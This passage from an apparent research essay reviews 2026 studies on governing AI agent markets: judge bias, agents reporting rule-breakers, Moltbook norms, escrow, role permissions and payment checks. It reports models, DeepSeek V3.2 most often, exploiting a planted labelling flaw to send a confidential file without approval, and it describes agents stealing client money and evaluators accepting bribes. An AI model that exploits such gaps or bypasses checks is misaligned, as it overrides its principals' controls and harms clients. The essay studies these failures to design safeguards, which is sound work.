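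Other tests found no consistent favouritism. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed almost no bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests whether models respond safely in matters involving children, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own family. Of these tasks, that one is the closest to judging whether an agent broke a rule. The evidence for shared mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence for favouritism, and a market can test a particular judge for favouritism before using it.

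In Ye and Steinhardt's main experiments, the good agents, the bad agents and the verifier all came from the Qwen3 family, although the verifier was a much smaller model. The good agents still reported many bad ones, so sharing a model family does not prevent agents from reporting each other when their training or instructions differ. The researchers did not test whether a verifier from another family would have made fewer mistakes.

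Shared errors matter most when the judge has to interpret something. If $70 is missing from an account, any model can confirm it from the payment record. Judging translations and advertisements takes interpretation, so the market could have people review a random sample of those verdicts, including unanimous ones. The market knows which model its judge runs on because it can choose the judge, but it usually has to take the operator's word for which model the accused agent or the reporter runs on.

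### What agents do about violations on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network from early 2026 where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw and fetch a list of instructions from the site every 30 minutes. Moltbook shows how agents respond to each other's violations outside an experiment.

Most agents do very little to report or judge other agents. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. The comments received 1,084 downvotes. The ten accounts that published the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The researchers found no evidence that agents enforced their communities' norms.

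In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion because they count complaints as enforcement. Nearly 600,000 automated posts for creating a digital token flooded the site. Agents in other communities wrote 886 posts about them, of which 305 were complaints, or about one for every 2,000 token posts. Feng and colleagues do not show that complaining reduced the token posts. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts. But they identified those replies by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", which are weak evidence that an agent was objecting.

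Agents on Moltbook also rarely answer criticism. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from before language models were common. After someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. The keyword search for challenges was less accurate on Moltbook, and correcting for this lowers Reddit's rate from about 33 times Moltbook's to about 11 times.

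The main reason may be that the agents never see the criticism. In a controlled test, GPT-5.4 showed signs of correcting or clarifying its comment in 40.9% of cases when it could read the challenge, but in only 7.8% when it could not. When the researchers replaced the challenge with an equally long comment on a related topic that challenged nothing, the rate was 7.3%.

Moltbook's written rule against cryptocurrency promotion probably had little effect. After the site added the rule to its instructions, such posts in the largest community fell by 83%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign that the rule worked. But their figures imply that all other posts there fell by about 79% over the same period.

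Identity on Moltbook is also too weak to support reporter scores. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had stopped at least two days before the study ended, so most would have had little time to build a record. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that almost nobody ran several agents, because nearly every agent was linked to a different X account. However, 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no description. Many could belong to people who rarely use X, but one person could also have created many of them.

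Agents may also need a reminder to report. In early trials of the chatbot environment, Ye and Steinhardt found that agents concentrated on writing a good answer and rarely considered reporting, even when an opponent had clearly broken a rule. They then added a reminder to each round's prompt. In an open market, the operator writes the prompt and has little reason to spend money on reporting strangers, unless the market pays for valid reports or the report removes a competitor.

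## Rules that work without knowing who the agent is

Reports, reputations and fines all depend on knowing something about who acted. But institutions also govern in large part by limiting what anyone can do. A cash machine, for example, pays out no more than the account allows, even if the customer is dishonest. Institutions can therefore govern agents without deterring them, contrary to what the sceptical argument assumes.

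Suppose the client in the market with $100 jobs wants leaflets printed. The agent has to choose a printer, place the order and pay. So far, the client has sent the agent $100, and the agent could steal $70 of it. The market could instead keep control of the money and limit what any agent can do with it.

### Permissions tied to a role

The client pays the $100 to the market. Whichever agent takes the job gets the role of purchaser, which permits it to ask for quotes, place one order and request one payment to a registered printer. The market's software carries out a request only if the sender's role permits it, much as AMELI's governors filter messages, so a request to send $70 to the operator's own wallet fails.

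When software blocks forbidden payments, continuity, stake and response are no longer necessary. The client keeps the money even if the agent disappears, owns nothing and ignores every threat. Detection is still necessary, but the software has to recognize a forbidden request before the payment instead of afterwards. It needs to attribute the request only to the role that the sender holds in the current session.

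A role can still permit too much. If the operator registers as a printer, its agent can order leaflets from the operator itself without exceeding the purchaser's permissions. The market therefore also needs a way to withhold payment until the leaflets exist.

### Escrow that pays only for accepted work

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work is done. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, describes an escrow program for agents. Each job has a client, a provider that does the work and an evaluator that judges it.

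1. The client creates the job, names the evaluator and sets an expiry date.
2. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into escrow. The client can no longer withdraw the money alone.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash of a file.
4. If the evaluator approves, the program pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects the work, the program refunds the client.
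5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund.

Under escrow, a provider that delivers nothing isn't paid, so the client doesn't need to find it (attribution), recognize it later (continuity) or take anything from it (stake). Escrow still requires detection, which becomes the evaluator's job. The money is protected even without response, but the work gets done only if the agent or its operator wants the payment.

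This works for a translation, which an agent can finish without spending the client's money, but less well for the leaflets, because somebody has to pay the printer first. Crapis and colleagues describe an extension for jobs that need working capital, such as exchanging one digital currency for another. The extension forwards the client's capital to the provider at the start, and the provider must hand over the new currency before it can submit the job. If the provider never submits, the standard refund covers only the service fee, so the provider could still keep the capital. To prevent this, the market could pay the printer directly, or the provider could pay the costs itself and claim them back, though that excludes operators with little cash.

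### Checks on each transaction

If the market pays the printer, the market's software can check before each payment that this printer quoted this price, the client approved the order, no earlier payment covered it and the total is at most $100. Like role permissions, these checks don't require continuity, stake or response. They need even less attribution, because the software rejects an invalid payment no matter who requests it, but detection now depends on an accurate record of the job.

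*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested how much the choice of record matters. A language model planned work for an organization called Alpha and held a confidential file, which it could give to a specialist at Alpha or to one at another organization, Beta. The Beta specialist's work usually earned a higher payoff, but the file could go to Beta only after approval or an authorized removal of sensitive material. Ordinary code determined which actions took effect. The main comparison ran four models through 384 episodes under each of six sets of rules.

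| Rules in force | Episodes with a violation | Episodes completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original restriction | 7 | 359 |
| Automatic check of the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Automatic check of the original restriction and later approvals | 0 | 367 |

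All 22 violations under the weaker check occurred in scenarios where ordinary processing could change the file's label to "allowed" even though nobody had approved the transfer. The researcher built in this flaw to see whether models would use it. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models committed none. In the printing job, the equivalent mistake would be to check a payment against an order form that the agent can edit.

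The detailed written rule and the stronger check both prevented every violation. The models never attempted a forbidden transfer under the written rule. In 51 episodes with the stronger check, they did attempt one, and the software blocked it each time. A written rule therefore works only if the model responds to it and the operator leaves it in the instructions, while the check depends on neither. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

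### Caps on what newcomers can hold

A cap on the money an account controls limits the loss if the other devices fail. As in the probation scheme described earlier, a new account controls only a small sum until it has completed some jobs. Limiting the loss from one account requires no detection, attribution, stake or response. Only agents that want a higher limit need a lasting identity, and they have good reason to help the market recognize them. An operator that abandons an identity with a bad reputation starts again at the lowest limit.

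The cap has to be above zero, because an agent that gets no business can never build a record. Gatta and colleagues give newcomers a little initial business in their model for the same reason.

A cap can also deter theft, but how high it can be then depends on what a new account costs. The $26 limit calculated earlier assumes that abandoning an account costs $25. If an operator can open accounts in bulk for $5 each, the limit falls to $10. If accounts are free, it falls to $6, which is the fee.

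Limits per account do little against an operator with many accounts, since 100 accounts with a $26 limit each can take $2,600. The market could instead set one limit for all newcomers together, such as $1,000 of client money a week. If agents can steal 70% of what they control, newcomers can take at most $700 a week, whether they belong to one operator or 500. The market doesn't need to know who the operators are to apply this limit, but one operator could use up the whole limit and shut out honest newcomers.

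Announcing a limit can change what agents ask for. In another experiment by Abdullah X, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and no request could count for more than 30. Some agents needed less than 30 and were told to maximize total welfare. They asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 decisions when the limit was hidden, and in 16 of 256 when they could see it. This number fell to zero when agents were told to ask only for what the task needed. The effect is small, but it suggests that market operators should check whether agents treat a published maximum as a target.

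### How much depends on the agents

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) uses a simulated mining settlement to find out which safeguards depend on the agents and which on the system around them. Five agents had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A ledger accepted or refused each action by checking it against the state of the simulated world, regardless of who the agent was or what it believed.

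The researchers then shut the agents down mid-task and restarted them without their private memory. The new agents recovered their duties from the ledger, and the first accepted action came 20 simulated minutes after the shutdown. No work counted twice. The researchers also replaced the original scripted agents with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across 24 runs with the two kinds of agent, the ledger again accepted no duplicate work.

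In a third test, they told scripted agents about a batch of ore that did not exist. Agents set to trust the source, or to accept its claims without a trust check, tried to act on the false information about 900 times per run, while agents set to distrust the source never tried. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. In the printing market, similar checks could stop a deceived agent from paying for a nonexistent order, but the agent might keep requesting the payment all week while the client waited for leaflets.

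The evidence is weaker for the safeguard against false claims of finished work. The language-model agents made 2,581 claims that work was finished, and all were true, so the check never had to reject one. Marsden and colleagues did not test agents with an incentive to get around the ledger. Their results show that the safeguards keep working when agents are confused, deceived or replaced, which is a large part of the identity problem, but not when an agent is determined to steal.

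The effects of incentive-based rules depend much more on the model. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three agents had to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target, and a rule determined who was removed if they fell short. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and changed only this rule. The average share of agents removed differed by 22 to 58 percentage points between the best and worst rules, depending on the model.

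No rule was best for every model. The safest rule for six models removed nobody until the last round, then removed everybody if the group had failed. But with Gemini 3 Pro, that rule removed 41% of agents, compared with 9% under a rule that removed the richest agent after each failed round. Removing the richest was the worst rule for four other models. A market operator therefore can't assume that a rule tested on one model will work on another, whereas a payment check blocks the same payments whichever model requests them.

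Identifying an agent in a rule can harm that agent. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the other agents let the poorest agent be removed in 22% of games when the rule did not specify who would be removed, and in 81% when it did, although the payoffs were the same. Over repeated rounds, agents worked out the hidden rule from earlier removals, so leaving this out only delayed the problem.

### The evaluator still has to be trusted

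Escrow prevents a provider from taking the payment without the evaluator's approval, but the evaluator can misuse that power. The security section of *ERC-8183* warns that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and the standard has no procedure for disputes. The client may also be the evaluator, and can then receive a translation, reject it and get its money back. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, also describes the evaluator as a new point of attack.

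A program can replace the evaluator when the task has a checkable answer. In another review titled *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the ERC-8183 escrow on a local test blockchain with jobs that required the correct hash of a document.

| Who decides on payment | Incorrect work paid | Correct work paid |
|---|---|---|
| A designated account, at its discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the evaluator's operator has to start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
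| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers designed these test conditions, so the figures show what each arrangement allows, not how often evaluators cheat. The second row shows that an accurate test helps an honest provider only if someone runs it before the job expires, and the provider has the strongest reason to do so.

Most translations have no such test. Sun and colleagues asked language models to judge 120 answers to ordinary requests. Human raters had scored 48 of the answers as adequate and 72 as inadequate. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the inadequate answers and failed to approve 19 of the adequate ones. A larger model, Qwen3.6 Plus, approved 16 inadequate answers but failed to approve 25 adequate ones. Requiring a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, to agree with Qwen3.5 9B helped little, because Gemma never voted against an inadequate answer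 that Qwen had approved. The escrow program then carried out every decision, including the mistaken ones.

Evaluators can also take bribes. If an evaluator has no deposit, a bribe only has to exceed the value of its future work, which may be almost nothing for a new account. Sun and colleagues calculate the deposit b that each evaluator needs if t of them must approve a job, a false approval brings the attacker a gain g, and the market catches and penalizes each false vote with probability q:

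b > g / (tq)

If $100 is in escrow, one evaluator decides and the market can prove half of all false approvals, the evaluator's deposit has to exceed $200. If three approvals are required, each evaluator has to deposit more than about $67. If the market can prove only 1% of false approvals of translations, a single evaluator would have to deposit more than $10,000. The formula also assumes that attackers lose real money for false votes, so a penalty paid to the attacker's own account would not count.

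Detection, attribution, continuity, stake and response are therefore all needed again, this time for the evaluator. This is still progress, because a market may need only a few dozen evaluators for thousands of agents, few enough to verify properly. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant proposed a minimum deposit, a waiting period for new evaluators and partly random assignment, so that clients cannot choose a friendly one. Random assignment would help little if one operator ran most of the evaluators, which is another reason to verify who runs them.

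### Conduct outside the system's view

Some violations of a market's rules happen outside its software. *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes mWater, an electronic market for the right to use water in a Spanish river basin. The law requires buyers and sellers to register each transfer within 15 days, but under the local rules they have to start the registration themselves.

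In an example from Criado and colleagues, A sells a water right to B, and neither registers the sale. A then sells the same right to C for an overlapping period, and C registers. The market has no sign of a problem until C tries to draw water and finds none, because B is already using it. C files a grievance, the market summons all three, and a jury hears them and sanctions A and B. Criado and colleagues say such double sales happen in Spain.

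Criado and colleagues state that the grievance procedure cannot work with anonymous agents, because the market has to summon the parties. If A were a language-model agent whose operator had already closed its account, there would be nobody to sanction even if C proved the double sale.

The market could prevent part of the problem by recognizing a sale only once the register records it, and locking the right for that period. A could then not register a second sale of the same right. But B could still pump water without a valid right unless the basin had a valve that opened only for registered users. Without such a valve, the market would need inspections and penalties.

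When nobody sees the act, extra evidence can matter more than a stricter rule. In one part of the mining simulation, saboteurs weakened the supports of a mine at night, and a tribunal later had to explain the collapses. Adding a record of what each warning sign had shown before it changed reduced false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 cases of real sabotage. When Marsden and colleagues removed all the physical traces, a tribunal that used the inhabitants' beliefs blamed innocent parties in 60 of 102 cases. A tribunal that ignored those beliefs blamed nobody but left all 102 unexplained. A market that has only hearsay about a violation may do better to compensate the victim than to fine somebody.

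### Good faith and useful exceptions

A payment check cannot enforce the rule "act in good faith", because whether an agent complied depends on what it knew and why it acted. Suppose an agent recommends a printer without telling the client that the printer has a record of late deliveries. The quote is real, the price is correct and the payment is within the limit. The market can prevent this omission by requiring agents to show delivery records with every quote. But it cannot list every fact that an honest agent would mention, so it still needs a sanction for deception and someone to judge complaints.

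Strict rules also block useful acts. If the purchaser role allows payments only to registered printers, the agent can't use a cheaper local shop that hasn't registered. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, another participant noted that the proposal's single sequence of payment, delivery and approval fits some financial jobs badly, such as investments that an agent opens and later has to close.

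A procedure for exceptions can reduce this drawback. In Abdullah X's experiment, a blocked agent could choose another action, and in 44 of the 51 episodes where the stronger check blocked an attempt, the agent then finished the task within the rules. The agent could also use the outside specialist if it got approval. Mao and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which financial agents can make approved types of transaction within strict limits, while people decide on exceptions. People have limited time to review exceptions, so a market has to set its rules loosely enough that most honest jobs don't need one.

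### Which norms still need a sanction

A market can prevent agents from breaking a prohibition if the forbidden act has to pass through the market's software and a program can recognize the act from a reliable record. Obligations are harder to enforce, because software can stop an agent from paying the wrong printer but cannot make it order the leaflets. Escrow makes payment conditional on meeting the obligation, so the client doesn't lose the money if the agent fails to order the leaflets, but may still miss the deadline.

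| Norm | Can the market prevent a violation? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for the approved order | Yes, if it controls the money | A record that the agent cannot change |
| Take no payment for unaccepted work | Yes, through escrow | A reliable test or a trustworthy evaluator |
| Finish the job by Friday | No | A refund, and a sanction if delay causes further loss |
| Sell a right only once | Yes, within its register | Inspection and sanctions for use outside it |
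| Run only one account, or do not trade with yourself | Not without verified operators | Identification, and a sanction for hidden accounts |
| Do not deceive clients | Only particular, predictable forms | A judge and a sanction |
| Judge other agents' work honestly | Only where a program can do the judging | Verified evaluators with something to lose |

The first row covers the $70 theft that makes the sceptical argument look so strong. The market can prevent this theft without identifying the agent or its operator, as long as clients trust the market to hold the $100. The sixth row covers a dishonest recommendation that costs the client $70. In that case, the market still has to find someone who can bear a sanction.
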